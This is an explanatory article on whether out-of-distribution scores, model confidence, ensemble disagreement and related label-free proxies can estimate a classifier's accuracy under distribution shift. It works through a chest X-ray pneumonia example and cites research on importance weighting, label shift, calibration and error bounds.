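# Can out-of-distribution scores and other proxies stand in for measured model accuracy?

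## What a proxy for accuracy is and why evaluators want one

The accuracy of a machine-learning model is the share of its outputs that are correct. To measure it directly, an evaluator samples the data of interest, obtains the correct answer (the label) for each item and counts the matches. Where labels are slow, expensive or missing, evaluators often use a proxy for accuracy, a quantity that needs no labels and is treated as a sign of how accurate the model is. Examples include the model's own confidence and a score for how unusual its inputs look. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory value that stands in for survival.

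### A pneumonia classifier at a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them on X-rays from others. They trained one network on scans from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those scans are its source data, the data used to train and validate a model. The scans on which it was then tested, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana, are target data. P denotes the distribution of inputs x and labels y in the source data, and Q denotes their distribution in the target data. The accuracy of a model f on the target data is Q(f(x) = y), the probability that its output for a random target scan matches the label.

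Zech and colleagues reported a related measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NIH network scored 0.750 on fresh NIH scans, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. The drop at Mount Sinai is statistically clear, while the one in Indiana is within sampling error. But the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a loss as large as Mount Sinai's remains possible.

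They could compute all this because they had labels for every site. A hospital that has just installed such a model usually has only the developer's figure from the source data, which can be far too high. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two sites and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so a network could do well on the pooled data by recognising the hospital. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone scored 0.861.

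### Why labels are scarce

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, cite the cost of expert annotation and of the laboratory tests that confirm a diagnosis. They add that scans arrive without correct answers after deployment, which makes performance "difficult (or impossible) to assess". A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), adds that correct answers can be delayed and that, when a system gives advice, its recommendation may change the outcome. If the model flags a patient and early treatment works, the record doesn't show what would have happened without the flag.

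Cheap labels exist, but they contain errors. Many public X-ray collections use labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compares such labels with expert readings of the images for one finding, an enlarged heart, and reports near-zero agreement, mostly because the finding was absent from the written reports. The NIH and Mount Sinai labels in the pneumonia study were also extracted by software, so even those "direct" measurements contain an unknown amount of label error.

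The shortage is worse in safety evaluation, because the cases that matter most are often rare or hazardous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that developers may leave a class of data out of both training and test sets because it is too rare, or too expensive or dangerous to collect. The Indiana X-rays are a milder example. Curators labelled 3,807 of them by hand, but only the 39 that show pneumonia can be used to estimate how often the model misses it.

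### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Four kinds recur in the literature, and the new hospital supplies an example of each.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). The new hospital uses portable X-ray machines, so its images look different, but any given image carries the same chance of pneumonia as before.
- Label shift: the class frequencies change, Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Pneumonia is more common at the new hospital, and looks the same when it occurs.
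- Concept shift: the relation between input and label changes, Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). The new hospital's radiologists apply a broader definition of pneumonia, so an image that counted as healthy now counts as a case.
- Subpopulation shift: groups already present in the source data change their shares. The old hospital saw some emergency patients, and the new one sees mostly emergency patients.

The categories overlap in practice. Label shift, for example, also changes the probability of each label for a given image. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in scans with pneumonia as in scans without. By Bayes' rule, a scan with that shadow has an 11% chance of showing pneumonia where the prevalence is 1.2%, and an 84% chance where it is 34.2%. The term concept shift is best reserved for changes that differences in prevalence don't explain.

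Under label shift, accuracy can change a lot even when the model's skill does not. A useless model that labels every scan healthy is 98.8% accurate on the NIH data and 65.8% accurate at Mount Sinai. AUROC does not depend on prevalence in this way, because it compares the model's scores for a random sick patient and a random healthy one. Something besides prevalence must therefore have caused its fall from 0.750 to 0.695. The images may differ between the two sites, or the labels may, since each site's labels were produced by different software.

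Some inputs belong to none of a model's classes. If a classifier must choose among a fixed list of lung diseases and a patient has a disease that is not on the list, no available output is correct. Accuracy is undefined for such an input, and the only good response is to withhold an answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. It has a correct label for an ape of an unfamiliar breed but none for a meerkat.

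### What an out-of-distribution score measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector assigns each input a number for how unlike the source data it is, and flags the input if the number passes a threshold. Most detectors for classifiers reuse quantities that the network computes anyway. For each class k the network produces a raw score zₖ, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into values that sum to one:

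pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of these values:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top class, as a baseline for detecting both unusual inputs and wrong answers. A low value marks the input as unusual.

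Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

T is a constant, often set to 1, and higher energy means a more unusual input. Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 2 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.9997, and so do logits of 5 and −3, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. The energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on two real images. A classifier trained on ten kinds of everyday object gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a picture like those it was trained on and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy is still a standard part of newer detectors such as *TriScore* (2026), which first subtracts each class's average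 logit because some classes get high logits whatever the input.

Distance scores look further inside the network, at the vector of features φ(x) that it computes before its final layer. If μₖ is the average feature vector of class k in the training data and S is the covariance matrix of the features, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

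The matrix S⁻¹ scales distance in each direction according to how much the features normally vary along it, so a small step counts as large in a direction where training images hardly differ. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses features on the grounds that the softmax output can show high confidence for abnormal inputs just because they lie far from the boundary between classes.

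Researchers also usually grade these detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random source input. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the one threshold in use. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with that same object classifier, replacing softmax with energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of source images, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 51% to 33%.

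AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank inputs well even if its scores mean little in themselves. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually got higher confidence. The 91% cannot be read as an estimate of accuracy, because noise has no correct label.

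Proxies for accuracy fall into four families: novelty, which covers OOD scores and other measures of distance from the source data; confidence; agreement between models; and automated judging. The families overlap, and maximum softmax probability belongs to both the novelty and confidence families. In a hospital example of automated judging, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes language models that read radiologists' reports to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain.

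### What the proxy has to decide

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the decision it serves. Suppose first that the hospital wants to stop individual bad readings. Jaeger and colleagues' rule is to output the model's answer if the score g(x) is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise to withhold it. For this the proxy needs input-level validity, meaning that it must separate wrong outputs from right ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers usually test OOD detectors against an "outlier label", which records whether the input came from another dataset, when the stated purpose calls for a "failure label", which records whether the model got it wrong. The two labels disagree when the model misreads an ordinary-looking X-ray, which is a failure but not an outlier. They also disagree when the model correctly reads an odd-looking X-ray, and a detector that flags it sends a good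 answer to a human unnecessarily. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, suggest that a safety argument could instead use evidence that the model's error rate on the inputs the detector accepts stays below a fixed limit.

A hospital that has yet to buy a model may instead want to find the most accurate of five candidates using its own unlabelled scans. This requires a proxy with model-level validity, meaning that when models are compared on the same data, better proxy values go with higher accuracy. The proxy can do this without identifying any individual misread scan. The natural measure of model-level validity is the rank correlation between proxy values and accuracy, which runs from −1 when the two orders are reversed to 1 when they are identical.

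The last decision is whether a model already chosen is accurate enough on a new dataset. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes diagnostic models trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai that a developer would like to deploy in Guangzhou, where only unlabelled images are available. This decision requires a proxy with shift-level validity, meaning that it distinguishes harmless shifts from harmful ones for one model across many datasets. If the developer also needs a figure to compare with a safety limit, the proxy must estimate the accuracy itself rather than only rank the datasets correctly.

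A proxy that identifies individual errors may not track accuracy across datasets. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans at its old hospital, with confidence 0.95 whenever it is right and 0.85 whenever it is wrong. At a new hospital it is right on 70%, with confidence 0.97 when right and 0.93 when wrong. Confidence separates right from wrong predictions perfectly within each hospital (an AUROC of 1), but average confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.96 while accuracy drops by twenty percentage points. A proxy can also track accuracy across hospitals without identifying individual errors. If accuracy falls steadily with image noise, a hospital's average noise level tracks the model's accuracy from site to site, but it gives every scan at a site the same score.

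Model-level validity, or whether a proxy ranks models correctly, is also separate from whether the proxy tracks changes in accuracy. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% at the old hospital and 70% and 60% at the new one, while a proxy gives them 0.9 and 0.8 at both. The proxy ranks the models correctly at each hospital but does not reflect the 20-point drop in their accuracy. Another proxy could track each model's decline exactly but rank the worse model first, because it runs ten points too high for that model and ten points too low for the better one.

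Novelty is most tempting as a stand-in for accuracy at the shift level, because a change in the data is often easy to detect. How easy depends on what the evaluator compares. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled public image collections to create known shifts, then tested for them statistically. On mammograms, with 250 examinations per test, comparing the model's outputs caught 25% of the changes in scanner, while comparing image features caught at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. Comparing outputs did better for changes in disease prevalence. These percentages measure how often the tests detected a change, not how much accuracy the model lost, which could be a great deal or none. In the pneumonia study, a separate network correctly identified the hospital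 from the X-ray alone for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans, yet the model trained on NIH scans lost 0.055 of AUROC at Mount Sinai and perhaps nothing in Indiana.

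## Theory: what unlabelled data can reveal about accuracy

Detecting a change in the data does not reveal its effect on accuracy, because accuracy depends on the inputs that occur, the model's output for each of them, and how often that output is correct:

accuracy on Q = Σₓ Q(x) · Q(y = f(x) | x)

Unlabelled target data give the input distribution Q(x), and running the model gives its predictions f(x). Accuracy also depends on the label rule Q(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input. An OOD score depends only on the input, the model and sometimes the training data, so it stays the same when only the label rule changes. The model's confidence and its agreement with other models also stay the same.

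### Two hospitals with identical scans

Suppose that 90% of a pneumonia model's source scans come from fixed X-ray machines and 10% from portable ones. The model is right on 95% of fixed-machine scans and 80% of portable scans, so its source accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 93.5%. At a new hospital, 40% of scans come from portable machines, and the scans of each type look the same as before. An OOD detector gives fixed-machine scans a score of 1 and portable scans a score of 3. The model's confidence is 0.95 on fixed-machine scans and 0.80 on portable scans.

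If doctors at the new hospital define pneumonia as those at the old one did, the model's accuracy there is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 89%. If they instead use a broader definition for portable scans, and the model matches their diagnosis on only half of those scans, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 77%.

| | R1 / R2 scans | Mean OOD score | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
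| Old hospital | 90% / 10% | 1.2 | 0.935 | 93.5% |
| New hospital, same definition | 60% / 40% | 1.8 | 0.89 | 89% |
| New hospital, broader definition | 60% / 40% | 1.8 | 0.89 | 77% |

The scans, outputs and scores at the new hospital are identical under both definitions. Any method that works without target labels must therefore give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least six percentage points for one of them. The rise in the OOD score correctly reflects the larger share of portable scans, but it doesn't show whether accuracy fell. If the new definition matched the model's output on every portable scan, accuracy would rise to 97%.

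Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the evaluator knows the source distribution P(x, y) and the target input distribution Q(x) exactly, so sample size is not a limitation. Under this assumption, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the evaluator's knowledge and assumptions about the shift leave only one possible distribution of labels given inputs, Q(y|x). Identifiable means that only one accuracy value is consistent with what the evaluator knows and assumes.

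One direction of the proof is simple, because accuracy can be calculated directly from a known label rule. For the other direction, suppose that two label rules remain possible in a yes-or-no task. They must differ on some inputs that actually occur. Take a classifier that answers "no" wherever the first rule makes "yes" more likely than the second rule does, and "yes" wherever the first rule makes "yes" less likely. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first rule than under the second, but the evaluator has the same information in both cases.

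The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so a particular one could still have the same accuracy under both rules, if it gains on R1 scans exactly what it loses on R2 scans. But without labels or a further assumption, the evaluator can't know that the changes cancel. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy, including their own, can work for every kind of shift.

### What a single score leaves out

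An evaluator who keeps only the OOD scores loses information that was in the scans. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. They split the inputs that share a score into two groups, then make one group more common and the other less common by the same amount. This changes the mix of inputs but not how often each score occurs. The construction works as long as a non-negligible part of the data shares its scores with different inputs, which is hard to avoid when one number summarises a whole image.

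Their result concerns only inputs, but a consequence for accuracy follows easily. Suppose that children's scans also get an OOD score of 3, and that the model is right on only 40% of them. A hospital with 60% R1 scans and 40% children's scans would produce the same scores as the hospital with portable machines, but the model's accuracy would be 73% instead of 89%. The label rule is the same in both hospitals, and an evaluator could discover the difference by looking at the scans, unlike a change of definition.

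Jaziri and colleagues also measured how much ordinary detectors confuse different shifts. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and five kinds of unusual input: photographs with adversarial alterations, mirror images, photographs with a fifth of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. Ten detectors separated unusual from ordinary inputs with average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. A small network trained to identify the kind of input from one detector's score was right only 32% to 53% of the time. With all ten scores it was right 71% of the time, so part of the confusion comes from reducing each input to a single score.

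These differences matter for accuracy because the classifier may well be right about a mirror image of a cat but cannot be right about a butterfly.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift the label rule stays the same, and the evaluator can reuse the labels from the source data. Let 1[f(x) = y] equal 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

accuracy on Q = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] · 1[f(x) = y]

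The ratio in brackets equals Q(x)Q(y|x) / P(x)P(y|x). Because Q(y|x) = P(y|x), it reduces to w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which contains no labels. Importance weighting averages the model's results on labelled source data using these weights. In the hospital example, the weights are 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 for R1 scans and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for R2 scans. The estimated accuracy is 0.667 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.80 = 89%. This is correct if the definition of pneumonia has not changed, but 12 points too high if it has changed as described.

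Large weights make the estimate less precise. Of 1,000 labelled source scans, about 100 would be portable, and these would receive 40% of the total weight. The estimate's standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the accuracy on the source data.

The method also needs overlapping support, meaning that any input in the target data could also have occurred in the source data. Otherwise P(x) is zero for some inputs and their weight is undefined. Suppose the new hospital takes 50% of its scans with fixed machines, 30% with portable machines and 20% with a new kind of machine. The known types contribute 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.715 to overall accuracy. The model could be right on all of the remaining scans or none, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 71.5% to 91.5%. An OOD detector may easily find the scans from the new machine, but importance weighting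 can't estimate the model's accuracy on them.

The example is also unusually convenient because the scans at the two hospitals differ only in their mix of machine types. If portable scans were harder to read at the new hospital than at the old one, weighting by machine type would give the wrong answer. Weighting by the full image would avoid this, but it requires estimating Q(x)/P(x) for inputs with thousands of pixels.

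### Label shift and corrected class frequencies

Covariate shift is often a poor assumption for diagnosis. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model that is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and flags 5% of patients in January. Label shift fits better here because in an epidemic the same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, while the symptoms of the disease may stay the same.

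If patients with a given diagnosis produce the same kinds of scan as before, the model must also label them in the same proportions as before. Writing ŷ for the model's output, Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y), and therefore

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ|y) · Q(y)

The evaluator can observe Q(ŷ), the frequency of each output on the target data. A confusion matrix built from labelled source data gives P(ŷ|y), how often the model produces each output for each true class. The evaluator can then solve a set of linear equations for Q(y), the class frequencies in the target data. The accuracy on the target data is Σ_y Q(y) · P(ŷ = y|y).

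For example, suppose a model flags exactly the scans that show a certain shadow, which appears in 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. At the old hospital, 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the model flags 17% of scans and is right on 89% of all scans. At the new hospital, it flags 38% of scans. If q is the share of patients there who have pneumonia, then 0.38 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), which gives q = 40%. The model's accuracy there is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86%.

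Lipton and colleagues also assume that every class in the target data occurs in the source data and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible when the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. If the rates are close, a small error in the share of flagged scans causes a large error in the estimate. In the example, the rates differ by 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged scans shifts the estimated share of pneumonia patients by about 1.4 points. For a weak model that flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the same error shifts the estimate by ten points.

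In *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) extend label-shift estimation to continuous labels and look for the most precise estimates that the label-shift assumption allows. They still need that assumption, and the source labels must still cover the range of the target labels.

The shadow example also shows how much the accuracy estimate depends on the kind of shift assumed. Under covariate shift, a scan with the shadow would still have a 47% chance of showing pneumonia, and a scan without it a 2.4% chance. The model's accuracy on the same unlabelled scans would then be 0.38 × 0.471 + 0.62 × 0.976 = 78%, rather than the 86% under label shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the inputs from each class follow a bell curve. Only the heights of the two curves change between source and target. This change is compatible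 with either kind of shift, and the two corrections generally give different error rates.

### Calibration on the target data

The evaluator can avoid naming the kind of shift by assuming instead that the model's confidence is calibrated on the target data. This means that among target inputs with confidence c, the model is right on a share c. Averaging over all target inputs then gives

mean confidence on Q = accuracy on Q

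At the new hospital in the table, the model's mean confidence is 0.89. Its accuracy is also 0.89 under the old definition of pneumonia, but 12 points lower under the broader one.

Even under covariate shift, a model that is calibrated on the source data can have an average confidence that differs from its accuracy on the target data. Suppose a model makes the same predictions as the original but assigns a confidence of 0.935 to every scan. It is calibrated at the old hospital, where 93.5% of its predictions are correct. At the new hospital its confidence would still be 0.935, but its accuracy would be 89% with no change in the definition. The original model avoids this error because its confidence matches its accuracy on each machine type.

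Using agreement between models to estimate accuracy depends on a similar condition. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) considers many networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the networks as a group are calibrated when all classes are pooled, the average rate at which two networks disagree equals their average error rate. An evaluator could then estimate the error by measuring disagreement on unlabelled data.

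Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reduce the proof to elementary probability. If a share pₖ(x) of the networks choose class k for input x, two random networks agree with probability Σₖ pₖ(x)². A random network's accuracy is the same if the true labels occur in the same proportions as the networks' votes, but can differ if they don't. In one of their examples, applied here to a group of networks, the true class is A 70% of the time and B 30%, but 20% of the networks choose A and 80% choose B. Two networks then agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, while a random network is right only 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time.

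Kirsch and Gal call the use of this result on new data "circular". Checking whether the networks are calibrated on that data requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. Assuming calibration carries over from the source data is also risky, since Kirsch and Gal found that calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on data like the training data.

### Error bounds from disagreement

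Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the model's error instead of an exact estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on target data. The critic represents a labelling rule that fits the source data about as well as the model does but, if correct, would mean the model performs badly on the target data.

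For any classifier h, the disagreement discrepancy Δ(f, h) is the rate at which f and h disagree on target data minus the rate at which they disagree on source data. If h is the true label rule y*, disagreeing with it means making an error, so

error on Q = error on P + Δ(f, y*)

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than Δ(f, h′), where h′ is the critic they have trained. With n_P labelled source examples and n_Q unlabelled target examples, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

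error on Q ≤ error on P + Δ(f, h′) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q)]

where the error on P and the discrepancy are now the values measured on those samples. The square root allows for sampling error. For δ = 0.01 it adds about 11 percentage points with 1,000 examples of each kind, and about 3 points with 10,000 of each.

In the hospital example, the most damaging critic disagrees with the model on every portable scan and agrees with it on all the others. It therefore disagrees on 40% of target scans and 10% of source scans, a discrepancy of 30 points. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on the model's error is 6.5% + 30% = 36.5%, which means an accuracy of at least 63.5%. Both accuracies in the table, 89% and 77%, satisfy this bound. But if the new definition made the model wrong on every portable scan, its accuracy would be 57% and the bound would be false.

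The bound can fail in this way because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that each input has one true label, the same in source and target data. This assumption excludes cases where doctors change their diagnosis of the same scan. If the diagnostic definition changes while the mix of scans stays the same, every critic has a discrepancy of zero, and the bound is just the source error plus the allowance for sampling.

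The assumption is more reasonable where the label rule is stable but the target inputs are new. Older bounds of this type cover the worst case over a whole class of classifiers and are usually too loose to rule out an error of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg use only simple critics, linear functions of the network's features or logits. They argue that if the model would have low target error under every simple rule that fits the source labels, then low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule.

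They tested the bound on 11 image collections with known labels. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods (discussed below), the version based on logits held in 98.9% of cases. Mean confidence avoided overstating accuracy in only 12% of cases, and average thresholded confidence, Garg and colleagues' estimator, in 30%. But the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for average thresholded confidence.

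Rosenfeld and Garg expected problems with domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network's features so that source and target data are hard to tell apart. This leaves the critic little opportunity to agree with the network on source data while disagreeing on target data. The logit version of the bound held in only 75% of these cases. A version based on the full features held in every case, with or without domain-adversarial training, but it differed from the true error by an average of 19 points with it and 28 points without it.

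### Checking the assumptions without labels

Unlabelled data can contradict some of these assumptions but can't confirm any of them. Covariate shift is the hardest to check because it concerns only the label rule and, apart from requiring overlapping support, doesn't restrict the target inputs. Any mix of familiar inputs is therefore compatible with it.

Label shift does restrict what the target inputs can look like, because they must come from the same classes mixed in new proportions. To check for it, Lipton and colleagues propose estimating the new class frequencies, reweighting the source data to match them, and comparing the reweighted inputs with the target inputs. A clear mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because covariate shift can produce the same inputs. In the shadow example, the check can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift,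 because a pneumonia rate of 40% reproduces the 38% of flagged scans exactly.

Calibration requires correct labels by definition. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption behind their disagreement bound is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Benchmark labels can show that the assumption held for past shifts, but whether it holds for the next shift is as uncertain as the model's error on that shift.

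Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give an example of what can go wrong when an assumption is false. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one simulation, less active customers became more common. In another, a database fault set the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero. Recorded activity fell in both simulations, but the fault didn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

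Importance weighting and optimal transport were each used to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of cancellations it catches. After the change in customers, importance weighting missed the true score by 0.01 on average. After the database fault it missed by 0.16, whereas assuming no change would have missed by 0.09. Optimal transport, which assumes the recorded inputs changed while the outcomes did not, missed by 0.41 after the change in customers and by 0.05 after the fault. When both changes occurred together, importance weighting missed by 0.11, optimal transport by 0.36, and assuming no change by 0.06.

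The simulated changes did not produce identical data, and an engineer might well have noticed the sudden excess of zeros. Leest and colleagues propose using records from the data pipeline, such as a log of failed joins between tables, to identify which process changed. These records cover only the parts of the system that engineers chose to monitor.

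## Experiments that compare out-of-distribution scores with model errors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can't detect a change in which label is correct for a given input, but many changes affect only the inputs, such as a new camera, worse lighting or an unfamiliar kind of object. Experiments are needed to find out whether the score tracks accuracy under these changes. Benchmarks can help because their images come with correct labels, so researchers can compare the inputs a detector flags with the inputs the model gets wrong.

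### What a perfect detector would miss

To test OOD detection at its best, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They knew which test images came from the source data, so they accepted all of those, rejected the rest, and counted the classifier's errors on the accepted images.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as source datasets and paired each one with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Three of the nine contained classes absent from the classifier's training data, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the source test images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small alterations computed to make the classifier fail. Testing each pair with two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, gave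 54 experiments.

Guérin and colleagues measured recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejects, and precision, the share of rejected images that the classifier got wrong. In the 18 experiments with unknown classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for the altered and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for unknown classes, because a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. It was well below 1 for the other kinds of image, where the detector rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

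The arithmetic behind these results is short. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let e_in and e_out be the model's error rates on source and OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector then has

recall = π · e_out / [π · e_out + (1 − π) · e_in]

precision = e_out

One of the classifiers, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, was right on 93.7% of the original test images, and its accuracy fell steadily as Guérin and colleagues brightened them. With equal numbers of original and unusual images, the formulas give these values:

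| Unusual images | Accuracy on them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| Brightness × 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness × 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |
| Unknown classes | none possible | 94% | 100% |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector appears most useful when the shift reduces the model's accuracy the most. Under the mildest brightening, it rejects four correct answers for every incorrect one.

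Recall also depends heavily on how common unusual inputs are, and adding whole datasets of them to a benchmark raises recall. If only one input in a hundred came from an unknown class, the same classifier would make most of its errors on ordinary images, and a perfect OOD detector would catch just 14% of all errors. The 7% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a deployed system, where the share of missed errors could be far larger.

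With the brightened images, it is also unclear where "out of distribution" (OOD) begins. At twice the normal brightness, the classifier is still right four times out of five, and nothing in the images determines whether they count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues mention one unambiguous definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But under this definition, whether a set is OOD depends on the model as well as the images, and an evaluator would need labels to apply it.

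The simulation provides little information about how real detectors compare, so Guérin and colleagues also ran six of them on the same 54 experiments, measuring how well each detected OOD images and how well it detected errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the feature vectors of the training images and flags whatever falls outside, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. Researchers who choose a detector by its OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one for detecting errors. Most of the methods also need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the best one for each experiment, which an evaluator without labels could not find.

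They also tried training the detector only on images that the model classifies correctly. Usually, every training image counts as an example of a safe input, even if the model misclassifies it. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out slightly raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box, from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68.

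### What real detectors measure

Real detectors differ from the simulated one in a way that can help or hurt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common methods measure something other than whether an input is OOD. Scores based on logits, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure the model's uncertainty about which of its classes the input belongs to. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input lies from the training data in a space the network learned for telling those classes apart.

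Out-of-distribution scores based on a network's features can fail when those features don't separate new inputs from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on images of dogs. The network didn't need to learn features that separate cats from dogs during training, and the cat and dog feature vectors almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

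To find out whether a better distance measure would help, the researchers used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each of several OOD datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the networks' features, using images labeled as OOD or not. Its performance is an estimate of the best that any detector could do with those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside the 1,000, even this classifier made mistakes. Its AUROC was still below 0.95 with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on images collected from across the internet.

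Ordinary detectors did worse than that ceiling. Much of the gap came from features that carry no information about the particular OOD dataset and add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the distance's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which unusual inputs would turn up in order to choose them.

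A network's uncertainty can be high for source images and low for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a network's predictions uncertain even though these are source images. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their categories, as about source images. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of source images, the logit scores accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

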